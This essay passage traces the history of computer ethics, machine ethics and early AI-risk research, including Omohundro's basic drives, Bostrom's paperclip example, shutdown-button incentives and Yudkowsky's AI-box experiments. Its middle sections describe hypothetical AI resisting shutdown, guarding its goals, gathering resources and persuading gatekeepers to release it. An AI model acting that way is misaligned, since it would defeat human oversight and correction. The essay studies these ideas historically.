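Wiener, the founder of computer ethics, worried about losing control of machines. *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) traces the subject to the early 1940s, when he was helping to develop an anti-aircraft cannon that could track a plane and calculate where it would go next. Terrell Ward Bynum, a philosopher who did much to organise the subject, tells the story at greater length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. Wiener apparently did not realise that he was starting a new branch of ethics. Many people thought him an eccentric given to fantasy, and hardly anyone followed him for three decades.

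In 1976 Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that computers made some of his cases harder and seemed to create entirely new ones. He proposed a new field called computer ethics and started a course on it, without knowing about Wiener's work on the same problems. In 1978 he put together a "starter kit" for other teachers, which according to Bynum covered privacy, computer crime, computer decisions, technological dependence and professional codes of ethics. Of these topics, technological dependence comes closest to gradual takeover by AI, but a society can depend on its machines without losing control of them.

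Maner's colleague Deborah Johnson published the first major textbook, *Computer Ethics*, in 1985, and it set the research agenda for more than a decade. Its main topics were the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power. Johnson later added hacking, technology for people with disabilities, and the internet's effect on democracy. AI takeover is not among these topics, nor is it among the three scenarios in *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, the opening chapter of a later edition, which are about a virtual rape, social networking, and the use of radio tags in caring for the elderly.

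Johnson and Maner disagreed about whether computers create new moral problems. Johnson believed they only give old ones "a new twist". Her approach works well for privacy, because people had laws and customs about it long before computers, but no such laws or customs exist for machines smarter than people. Maner thought some problems had no good analogy and would force people to find new principles. AI takeover could have counted as one of these, but the long debate he and Johnson started was mostly about topics like software and databases.

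### Moor's definition

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave computer ethics its most influential definition in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). He described it as "the analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology", together with the work of forming and justifying policies for using that technology ethically. A typical problem arises when computers let people do something new and no policy exists to guide them. Moor called this a policy vacuum. He expected many such vacuums because people can shape a computer to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them.

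Moor also worried that most of what a computer does is invisible. People can exploit this deliberately, like the programmer who paid fractions of a cent from other people's interest into his own account. Programmers can also build in assumptions without noticing. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never produced two independent faults at once, but two occurred together in the 1979 accident. Finally, a calculation can be so long that in practice nobody can check all of it, even though a person could inspect any part. In 1976 mathematicians used more than a thousand hours of computer time on such a calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

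Moor's gravest example was the military's use of computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Computers make mistakes, and there may be no time to check their output. But people deciding without computers might make even more. He concluded, "We must decide when to trust computers and when not to trust them."

This is very close to Wiener's point about criticism that comes too late. But Moor worried about abuse, hidden assumptions and miscalculation, while Wiener also worried about a machine that calculates correctly and pursues the wrong goal. Moor's definition could easily have covered that worry, since a machine more capable than its makers would surely create a policy vacuum. Computer ethicists did not define their subject in a way that excluded AI takeover.

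Some people in computing had already organised against the danger in Moor's example. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility formed in the early 1980s over the role of computers in nuclear war, and Bynum names it among the organisations that later led projects on the duties of people who work with computers. The profession could therefore organise around a possible catastrophe. But nuclear weapons and the computers that helped to decide when to launch them already existed, so a programmer could tell a particular government why a particular system might fail. People who worried about an ultraintelligent machine in 1982 had no existing machine to object to.

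### A field with other questions

Computer ethics grew quickly after 1985. Bynum and Maner organised a conference in 1991 that drew four hundred people from thirty-two American states and seven other countries. That same year, the body that accredited American computer science degrees began to require them to include a significant amount of computer ethics. A European conference series started in 1995, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* followed in 1999. Computer ethicists had paid posts, regular venues, compulsory teaching and long-running disputes, so questions about privacy and software ownership clearly belonged to their field.

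In his encyclopedia entry, Bynum chose six topics to represent the research: computers in the workplace, computer crime, privacy and anonymity, intellectual property, professional responsibility, and globalisation. He includes robot ethics and artificial intelligence among Wiener's interests and mentions the ethics of robots and software agents as recent topics, but he doesn't discuss AI takeover. He also describes Wiener's argument against machines that learn from war games as an attempt to reduce threats to security and peace. This is accurate but omits Wiener's view that a badly chosen goal made such machines dangerous.

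Computer ethicists did have access to Wiener's warning. The anthology *Computer Ethics* reprints his 1960 article near the front as a founding document, straight after an essay about him by Bynum. The next piece dates from 1968, so readers got Wiener's article without Samuel's reply.

In *The History of Digital Ethics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller contrasts the concerns of the data-processing era, such as privacy and data security, with issues that did not exist until later, including existential risk from AI. He is probably right about what ethicists were working on, but Wiener and Good had both raised the danger by 1960.

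Computer ethicists therefore can't be counted as the missing experts. They were qualified, organised and free to define their own subject, but there is no sign that they examined AI takeover and then rejected or deferred it.

### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT made the best-known ethical attack on AI research in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a book about what computers ought not to do. It appeared in the year Maner named his field. Weizenbaum, whose article Michie had circulated before the Villa Serbelloni meeting, had written a simple program in the 1960s that imitated some of a psychotherapist's conversation, and he was disturbed by how much other people read into it.

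Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reduces the book's argument to three steps in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require empathy and an understanding of human problems. Buchanan thought the first step was harder to apply than Weizenbaum supposed, since voters, for example, want officials to treat them as anonymous.

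John McCarthy, also at Stanford, circulated a hostile draft review that took Weizenbaum to claim that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that he had written the opposite: "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer learns from different experiences than people do, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in some human affairs. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy objected that deaf and blind people also learn from very different experiences, yet come to understand the world much as others do. But these people have human needs and a human brain, and grow up among other people, so their example proves little about machines.

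Wiener had feared something much like this, an intelligence with no upper limit that remains permanently alien to people. Weizenbaum drew a different conclusion from this idea. He argued that a computer should not act as a psychotherapist, even if it seemed to cure people, because patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. In his exchange with McCarthy, neither man asked what such an intelligence might do on its own initiative.

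One of Weizenbaum's guidelines would have covered AI takeover. He wanted scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and Good's ultraintelligent machine would have such effects. Buchanan replied that almost any research interesting enough to be applied in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. That is true, but he left out the word "irreversible", which limits the guideline to far fewer projects, because few technologies have unforeseen effects that people can never undo.

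Weizenbaum also complained that programs were becoming too complex for anyone to understand, and that managers and doctors no longer felt responsible for decisions based on them. Buchanan had a better answer to this complaint. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and that a competent manager would remain able and willing to overrule it. These are reasonable defences against gradual takeover, although Buchanan presented them as good management. He praised Wiener for raising the same concerns in a less inflammatory way, and quoted him on leaving to people what belongs to people and to computers what belongs to computers. He did not mention Wiener's claim that learning machines escape their makers' effective control.

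McCarthy proposed a public debate on five questions:

- whether science had become a slow-acting poison
- whether a computer could ever understand people
- whether any research could be called obscene
- whether compulsive programmers existed in a significant sense
- whether some of his colleagues were right in their approach to language.

McCarthy did not mention AI takeover. His 1972 letter shows that he knew of the possibility, but Weizenbaum had given him no reason to bring it up.

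Other reviewers were less hostile, but several objected to the book's tone. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, called it "a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Ben Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, told McCarthy that the book's important concerns were obscured by "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers. Stanford's AI laboratory thought the subject important enough to issue the reviews by Buchanan, Lederberg and McCarthy together as a technical report. Prominent AI researchers were evidently willing to spend time on an ethical critic, and with Weizenbaum they argued about human dignity, responsibility and the authority of science.

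### A planner that avoids harm

Nearly twenty years later, two AI researchers at the University of Washington asked how to stop machines "from causing us harm in the process of obeying our orders", a question much closer to Wiener's (Weld and Etzioni, 1994, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*). One of their examples is a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Another is a program that has to bring disk use below 90 per cent and deletes irreplaceable files to do it.

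Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. The stronger, "dont-disturb", specifies a condition and requires that whatever met it at the start still meets it after every action. The machine does not have to repair violations that existed at the start, so a machine that does nothing satisfies every constraint of this kind, and no set of them can be contradictory.

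Suppose the constraint is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a paper to free disk space. Before adding any action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Here it finds that the deletion would break the constraint if the paper has no copy. It then has four options:

1. It can ignore the problem if the harmful effect was already true at the start, but the paper exists, so this fails.
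2. If the action causes the effect only in certain circumstances, the planner can make sure those circumstances don't arise. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
3. It can make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the paper to tape first.
4. It can refuse the action and look for another way to free the space.

If every way of reaching the goal breaks a constraint, the machine disobeys the order.

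The weaker constraint, "restore", requires only that the machine clean up by the time it finishes, for instance by recompressing any files it had to expand. A direct order overrides it. Weld and Etzioni thought people would want a machine to refuse an order for the sake of safety but not tidiness.

They dropped the half of Asimov's first law that deals with inaction. A machine that tried to obey that half might neglect useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers, and they expected users to find it "extremely annoying".

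This is progress on Wiener's problem, because the machine no longer treats everything outside its goal as worthless. But someone has to list in advance whatever it must not disturb. An engineer could forbid it to disable its own off switch, and the planner would then reject any plan that did so. But Good's machine of 1970 defeats its off switch through advice alone, and no constraint would stop it unless somebody had foreseen and described that tactic. Weld and Etzioni's method also requires the machine to have all relevant information about the world, to be the only thing changing it, and to predict the effects of its actions perfectly. They stated these assumptions and said that the most important next step was to weaken them.

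They explained that they had started with such simple machines, using existing planning methods, because the robot brains Asimov had imagined were "not yet within our grasp". They expected the question to become more pressing as machines grew more powerful and autonomous. Their deferral was useful because they left a definition, a working method and a list of open problems for whoever took up the question next.

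Few people seem to have answered the call to arms quickly. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) appeared seven years after it. Etzioni himself later served on the sceptical AAAI panel.

### The growth of machine ethics

In 2005 AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics, which gave people interested in moral machines a shared name and a volume of papers. One contributor, Marcello Guarini, discussed how neural networks might learn to classify moral cases. At least one paper submitted to the symposium, Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), was about superintelligence. Hibbard argued that people have moved towards equality partly because their intelligence is roughly equal, and that intelligent machines could end this. Because people can design the motives of machines, though not the competitive motives they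 themselves evolved with, he called for a broad political movement to regulate machine motives.

Most machine ethicists were working on questions other than AI catastrophe. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes machine ethics as a new branch of AI research that drew in both computer scientists and philosophers. They studied what machines themselves do, whereas computer ethicists had studied what people do with machines. Machine ethicists agreed that an artificial moral agent should carry out its intended purpose safely, but disagreed about whether it could or should also make and justify its own moral judgements. They also disagreed about what moral structure to give it. Some wanted to build in utilitarianism, Kant's ethics or the golden rule, while others hoped to breed populations of programs and keep the most moral.

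Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), knew how the public pictured the danger. On the book's blog, they linked to an article about the Pentagon's search for software that would let a team of robots find people inside a building, and they followed the letters responding to a newspaper column on "the Rise of the Machines" (Wallach and Allen 2008). But robots that hunt people on a government's orders are still under someone's control. The book was about how to build artificial moral agents.

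### The charge that it was the wrong question

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that the ethics of superintelligence was "quite distinct" from any problem arising in existing automation and information systems. If he was right, an expert on the ethics of existing systems was not automatically an expert on superintelligence.

Carl Shulman and his co-authors, then visiting fellows at Yudkowsky's institute, explained the difference in a short paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo. They thought machine ethicists relied on four assumptions that suited the robots people expected to build soon but would fail for a superintelligence.

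One assumption was that a machine could not alter its own design. A machine that could would have to want to keep its existing goals. Another assumption was that people would always be more powerful than the machine and could therefore give it reasons to cooperate. If the machine became more powerful, nobody could force it to behave, so it would have to want the same outcomes as people, and want them for their own sake.

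Machine ethicists also assumed that they could test a machine in conditions much like those it would be used in. But a machine that grows more capable acquires new knowledge, options and incentives, so motives that produced harmless behaviour in the laboratory might later produce a catastrophe. Finally, they expected to improve their designs step by step under close supervision. An intelligence explosion might leave no time for this, in which case the machine would act on whatever goals it already had.

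This criticism is more useful than a general complaint of neglect, because a machine ethicist can answer it point by point. Only the last assumption depends on how fast machines improve. The others would fail even if machines took a century to become superhuman, although people would have longer to notice. Still, the description of machine ethics comes from its critics, and three pages are too few to describe a varied literature fairly. The critics acknowledged that the assumptions made design much simpler and "reflect the near-term future well", and they wanted machine ethicists to extend their work.

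Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *The singularity and machine ethics*, asked whether programmers could give human goals to a machine before it improved itself so much that nobody could stop it. They thought this would be very hard because people's values are complicated and people describe them badly, and they cited thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroscience as evidence. They recommended, as a promising approach, theories that equate what is good with what people would prefer under ideal conditions. One reader of *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* complained that it spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution would need to look like ("It just ends"), which was also a fair description of the subject in 2012.

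In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) proposed safety engineering as an alternative to machine ethics. They noted that work on the ethics of autonomous machines had grown rapidly over the past decade, under names such as machine ethics, robot ethics, machine morals and "ethicALife". They challenged scientists to build systems that would provably keep human-friendly values as they redesigned themselves. Weld and Etzioni had provided a roughly similar guarantee, but only for a planner that could not change itself and had all the information it needed.

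An engineering team can demand proof that a machine has a stated property without first deciding which ethical theory is correct. But the engineers still have to say which values count as human-friendly. If those values are slightly wrong, a proof that the machine will keep them makes things worse.

### Near-term machines as a first step

A machine ethicist could reasonably have replied that nobody in 2005 could experiment on a superintelligence, but plenty of people could build a hospital robot and find out how it went wrong. Researchers would learn to state moral requirements precisely enough for a machine, and they would develop the journals, students and methods that a harder problem would need. Weld and Etzioni's example of deleted files supports this reply because it is a small, manageable case of a machine doing what people said instead of what they meant. *The Ethics of Artificial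 Intelligence*, a later chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, treats the two subjects as related. It begins with near-future issues in AI, then discusses how AI can operate safely as it approaches human intelligence.

The reply works if lessons from weak machines carry over to strong ones. Some would, such as the need to define harm, but others might mislead. A researcher who has spent ten years correcting hospital robots after each mistake may rely on being able to correct them. That habit suits hospital robots but could be disastrous with a machine that can resist correction. Work on weak machines is also a first step only if someone intends to go on to strong ones, and mostly the critics were asking for that.

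Machine ethics therefore covered part of the question. Machine ethicists were the researchers most directly concerned with making autonomous machines behave well, and some of what they learned would matter however machines developed. But their work did not cover machines that could outwit or overpower their makers. An outsider in 2010 would have found no conclusion from them about whether such machines were likely to be dangerous, only a few papers urging them to look into it, mostly by people from the institutes where Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked.

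## Research on the question outside mainstream AI, 2000 to 2014

The critics who challenged machine ethicists' assumptions in 2009 were visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute, one of the few organisations that paid anyone to think about superintelligent machines. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was another, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge near the end of the period. Some people at these institutes worked on the question full time, unlike Wiener or the members of the AAAI panel. Whether they amounted to a field depends on how many there were and whether anyone competent tested their arguments.

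### Money and staff

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and they originally meant to build a superintelligence themselves. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the purpose they gave the American tax authorities until 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky knew that such a machine could be dangerous, but he thought people could control it if they gave it benevolent goals. Burden and colleagues are unsure when the institute stopped trying to bring advanced AI closer and turned to making it safe, but its stated purpose changed in 2007.

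The institute was tiny at first. *SIAI* (2011), a sympathiser's review of its tax forms for 2002 to 2009, shows that it ended 2004 with about $32,000. It then grew through a few large gifts. In 2007 three donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. In 2009 the institute reported losing $118,803 to theft.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from the later filings, here rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

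| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Salaries, including executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915,000 | 645,000 | 201,000 |
| 2011 | 946,000 | 956,000 | 321,000 |
| 2012 | 1,634,000 | 1,314,000 | 428,000 |
| 2013 | 1,722,000 | 702,000 | 301,000 |
| 2014 | 1,128,000 | 948,000 | 438,000 |

In 2014 Yudkowsky earned $103,120 and Muehlhauser, the executive director, earned $67,000. The organization's total wages that year would have paid for about six people at Muehlhauser's salary, and some of the staff were presumably administrators.

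The institute also did less research before 2013 than its spending suggests, because some of the money went to the Singularity Summit, a public conference it had started in 2006 with Thiel and Kurzweil. Its programme income, which in earlier years had come entirely from the Summit, fell from $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,000 in 2013. Its spending almost halved that year, and Muehlhauser announced that the institute would do less outreach and more mathematics.

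The Oxford and Cambridge institutes belonged to universities and did not file American tax returns of this kind, so their spending on AI is harder to isolate. Both also studied other threats to humanity, so a complete staff list would exaggerate the number of people working on AI. *Timeline of AI safety* puts the Cambridge centre's launch in July 2013, about eighteen months before 2015, though people often date it to 2012.

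Far more people worked in AI than at the Singularity Institute. About 1,200 universities had adopted Russell and Norvig's textbook by 2013. If each employed only one person in AI, those people outnumbered the institute's staff by about two hundred to one, without counting anyone at a company. The institute spent about $4.6 million in total from 2010 to 2014, less than half the $10 million Elon Musk gave in 2015 for a single round of research grants on AI safety.

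### Harmless goals and dangerous machines

Wiener had warned that a machine with a badly chosen goal could do great harm, and the new researchers argued that almost any goal might lead to such harm if the machine was capable enough.

In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As Burden and colleagues tell it, the machine would turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and stop anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom also considered the obvious remedy of asking for exactly a million paperclips and then having the machine shut down. But the machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, and counting again would always make it slightly more certain, so it would have a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment instead.

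*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave a general argument for this kind of behaviour. Omohundro, who worked at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, defined a "drive" as a tendency that a machine will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He argued that a machine that has a goal and can work out how to achieve it will try to understand and improve itself, because a better machine achieves more. To improve itself sensibly, it has to be clear about its goals, so it will come to represent them as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. It will protect that function from change, since a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. It will also try to avoid being damaged or switched off, and will gather resources, which are useful for nearly any goal.

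Omohundro's argument was a better answer than Wiener had been able to give to Samuel and McCarthy, who doubted that machines would have motives of their own. The machine it describes protects itself only because it can't finish its work if it no longer exists.

He allowed for exceptions, including some unusual systems that would want to modify their own utility functions. His definition of a drive also leaves room for engineers to remove it. But Nate Soares and colleagues found that this is difficult even for the simplest safeguard, a shutdown button. Suppose the designers assign a score to being shut down. If the score is too low, the machine will resist. If it is too high, the machine will behave badly to make people press the button. If the designers make the machine exactly indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. These problems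 come from the scoring alone, whereas the machine Good described in 1970 got round its off switch by cunning.

Bostrom brought these ideas together in 2012 in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, where intelligence means something like skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence's only goal could therefore be to make paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis, which extends Omohundro's drives, is that machines with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

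Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but it doesn't address which combinations engineers are likely to build. The thesis removes one reason for comfort, the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would be wise enough to behave well. Anyone arguing that catastrophe is likely still has to answer Garfinkel's later point about the aeroplane windows.

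Critics could also dispute the view of intelligence behind both theses. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about machines that maximise a utility function. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do this, so a machine might not need to either. Mark Waser challenged Omohundro directly in 2008, the year Omohundro's paper came out. He argued that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour, which would make highly capable machines less of a threat. A mathematical model that supported Omohundro and Bostrom, at least for simple agents, appeared only in 2016.

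Yudkowsky put his own case to academic readers in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wanted designers to be able to prove that a machine would always keep certain benign values, and that every machine it built would too. In earlier work he had proposed that those values might come from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and that a powerful machine should act on these improved wishes as far as people's wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues note that he left open how much agreement this required, and that he meant it as a philosophy of design rather than a blueprint.

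Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's idea that a confined machine could talk its way out. In two experiments in 2002 and another in 2005, he played the machine while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. All three gatekeepers let him out. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else could examine what had persuaded them, and three cases show very little about gatekeepers in general.

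Most of this work reached a small circle first. Omohundro presented his paper at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. Ben Goertzel, one of the three editors of its proceedings, was the Singularity Institute's director of research by the following year. Bostrom co-edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter. Of the ten papers and talks by its people that the institute listed for 2009, four were talks at its own Summit, four went to conferences on computing and philosophy, and none was listed as a journal article. Friendly editors can still be demanding, but outsiders had little sign that anyone unsympathetic had checked the work for mistakes.

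### Chalmers and his critics

That changed when David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, took up the subject. The Singularity Institute had invited him to speak at its 2009 Summit in New York, and he developed the talk into a paper of nearly sixty pages, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Chalmers, 2010).

The paper contains some of the best contemporary testimony that the question was orphaned. Chalmers wrote that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take a great interest in the intelligence explosion, but that "in practice, this has not been the case." The discussion had mostly taken place in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. He listed exceptions, including Bostrom, Moravec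 and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

Chalmers wanted critics to be able to say exactly which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

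1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades of it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of that.

Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed, stops intelligent beings from building such machines once they can. Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

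The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Good had assumed something similar, but Chalmers stated it explicitly, which gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

Chalmers also thought that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful machine that valued scientific progress and was indifferent to them. He considered whether the machine's intelligence might protect them. David Hume had held that a perfectly rational being could want anything, while Immanuel Kant had held that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view, as Bostrom later did, but said he could not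 be certain.

The journal then devoted two issues to replies. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls agreeing on the plan with Chalmers at a party after a conference on consciousness. As guest editor, he gathered invited and submitted papers from philosophers, AI researchers, neuroscientists and others. Twenty-six appeared, with nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors.

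Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made one of the most detailed attacks on Chalmers's argument. He pointed out that improvements can continue forever while the total gain stays small. For example, if the first adds ten units of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twenty. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), Chalmers answered that he had already excluded this case by stipulating that every step adds at least some fixed amount. This defeats the objection as McDermott stated it, but a critic can still ask why every generation of machines should manage a step of that size. Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument for AI++.

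His fallback argument was about speed. Even if machines could not become much cleverer than people, a machine might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought such a machine would be close enough to superintelligence for most purposes.

McDermott also doubted that a method good enough to build AI could be extended indefinitely. Chalmers replied that his second premise needed only a modest extension, and that his third did not rely on extending a single method. McDermott also made a more technical version of the objection, based on the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, answered that the argument needed a different notion of extending a method from the one he used. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott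 agreed with them, though they did not claim to have rebutted his whole paper. The journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper because of a misunderstanding with the editors.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence was already increasing. Average scores on intelligence tests had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture was developing as well. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to ninety points in three centuries, which might produce people cleverer than anyone alive, but by far less than a person is cleverer than a mouse.

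Hanson took a more original view of the danger, comparing the conflict between people and machines to the one between old and young, which societies manage through law and contracts. The old can pay the young to respect certain loyalties, and people might do the same with machines. Chalmers objected that machines much more powerful than people might not want anything people could offer and might have no reason to respect human law. Hanson was right that societies already have ways of living with people who want different things, but the young protect the old partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and machines would have no such expectation.

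The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that human minds can do things no ordinary computer can, and that an ordinary computer can never create something with those abilities, so AI could not reach or surpass human level. Chalmers replied that the systems an ordinary computer could imitate vary enormously in intelligence, and that Bringsjord had given no reason to think humans were near the top of that range. A machine might therefore surpass humans without any abilities beyond those of an ordinary computer.

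When Chalmers spoke at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience raised a clever objection, asking why Good's reasoning did not also apply to teaching. The best teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, perhaps because each generation of pupils has the same kind of brain and the gains run out. Chalmers thought designing machines might be different, but he recommended the comparison as an exercise.

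By Chalmers's count, about four of the twenty-six papers endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were completely sceptical. He thought only three of the seven complete sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail. He was also mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he identified as the weakest part of his case and on which he thought the whole argument might depend.

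These authors did not agree, and the tally of their views also depends on whom the editor invited. But in this exchange, unlike in the AAAI panel's report, Chalmers stated the question clearly, critics gave their reasons in print, and readers could see which objections still held after his reply.

Only part of this work was about takeover. By Chalmers's count, about twelve papers dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity would happen, and three, by Goertzel, Yampolskiy and Hanson, with how people should handle it. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would watch for attempts to build anything more capable until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a safe nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same ability, so a rival project would probably get ahead of it. Yampolskiy considered how to confine a dangerous machine and noted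 a precedent in computer security, Butler Lampson's 1973 work on how to stop programs leaking information. Other papers dealt with consciousness, personal identity and theology. Prinz argued in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that if Chalmers's reasoning worked, the singularity had probably already happened and people were living inside a simulation.

### Books, surveys and counts

In 2012, Eden, Moor and colleagues collected more of this work in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Moor's role as an editor shows that at least one leading computer ethicist had taken an interest by then. The book finally brought together AI researchers' scepticism, in the AAAI panel's interim report, and the Singularity Institute's arguments, in Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. In 2014, Müller edited a special journal issue on the risks of general AI.

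Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the many responses that people had proposed to the danger. The need for a survey is a sign that the subject was maturing. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed later research in *AI going rogue?*, report that Sotala and Yampolskiy also observed that blogs, books and commentaries without peer review dominated the debate.

Bareis and colleagues' own figures show how few academic papers there were. In September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for publications on AI that mentioned existential or catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, which fell to 188 once duplicates were removed, and kept 81 after reading the abstracts and then the papers. That total covers every year up to the search, including those after 2015, when the subject was growing fastest,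 so the number from before 2015 must be smaller.

The choice of search terms can distort such a count in both directions. More than half of the 188 publications were unsuitable, many because they mentioned existential risk only in passing, so a raw count of hits would exaggerate the amount of research. But the search would also miss papers that used only other terms, such as Good's "ultraintelligent" machines, Chalmers's "singularity" or Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI". Bareis and colleagues also accepted only papers in English, and their databases do not cover blog posts, where much of the argument before 2015 took place. A broader search would find more, but much of the extra material would not be peer-reviewed.

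Bareis and colleagues describe many of the claims in the papers they did find as bold but unsubstantiated, and complain that authors said too little about politics and the power of large technology companies. Philosophers also still treat the older arguments as positions that need an answer. David Thorstad, for example, criticised both Chalmers's and Bostrom's versions of the case in 2024.

### How far to trust the worried

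The staff of the Singularity Institute were not a fair sample of the people competent to judge the case for AI catastrophe, so their agreement that the danger was serious is weak evidence that it was. Someone who finds the case weak is unlikely to join an institute that exists to prevent catastrophe. She is more likely to read a few papers, reject them and return to her own work without recording her opinion. The staff also depended on few donors. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, as key funders of the early organisations. Some of these organisations also polled AI researchers, which raises a similar worry about who was asking the questions.

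Every field selects its members to some extent. Cancer researchers presumably think cancer is worth studying, and nobody distrusts them for it, but people outside the field can see that cancer exists. No superintelligence existed in 2010, and the institute's researchers were supposed to find out, among other things, whether there would ever be a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky's history counts a little against this suspicion. He started out as an enthusiast, predicting in 1996 that the singularity would arrive by 2021, and set out to build the machine himself. He later disowned the prediction and called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. He became more worried the longer he worked on the problem, which one would not expect of someone who had settled on his conclusion at the start. But he assumed that superintelligence was coming both before and after he changed his mind, so the change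 is not independent evidence for that.

In November and December 2008, he also debated Hanson, a capable critic, on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. They argued over whether one machine could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. The institute later published the exchange as a book.

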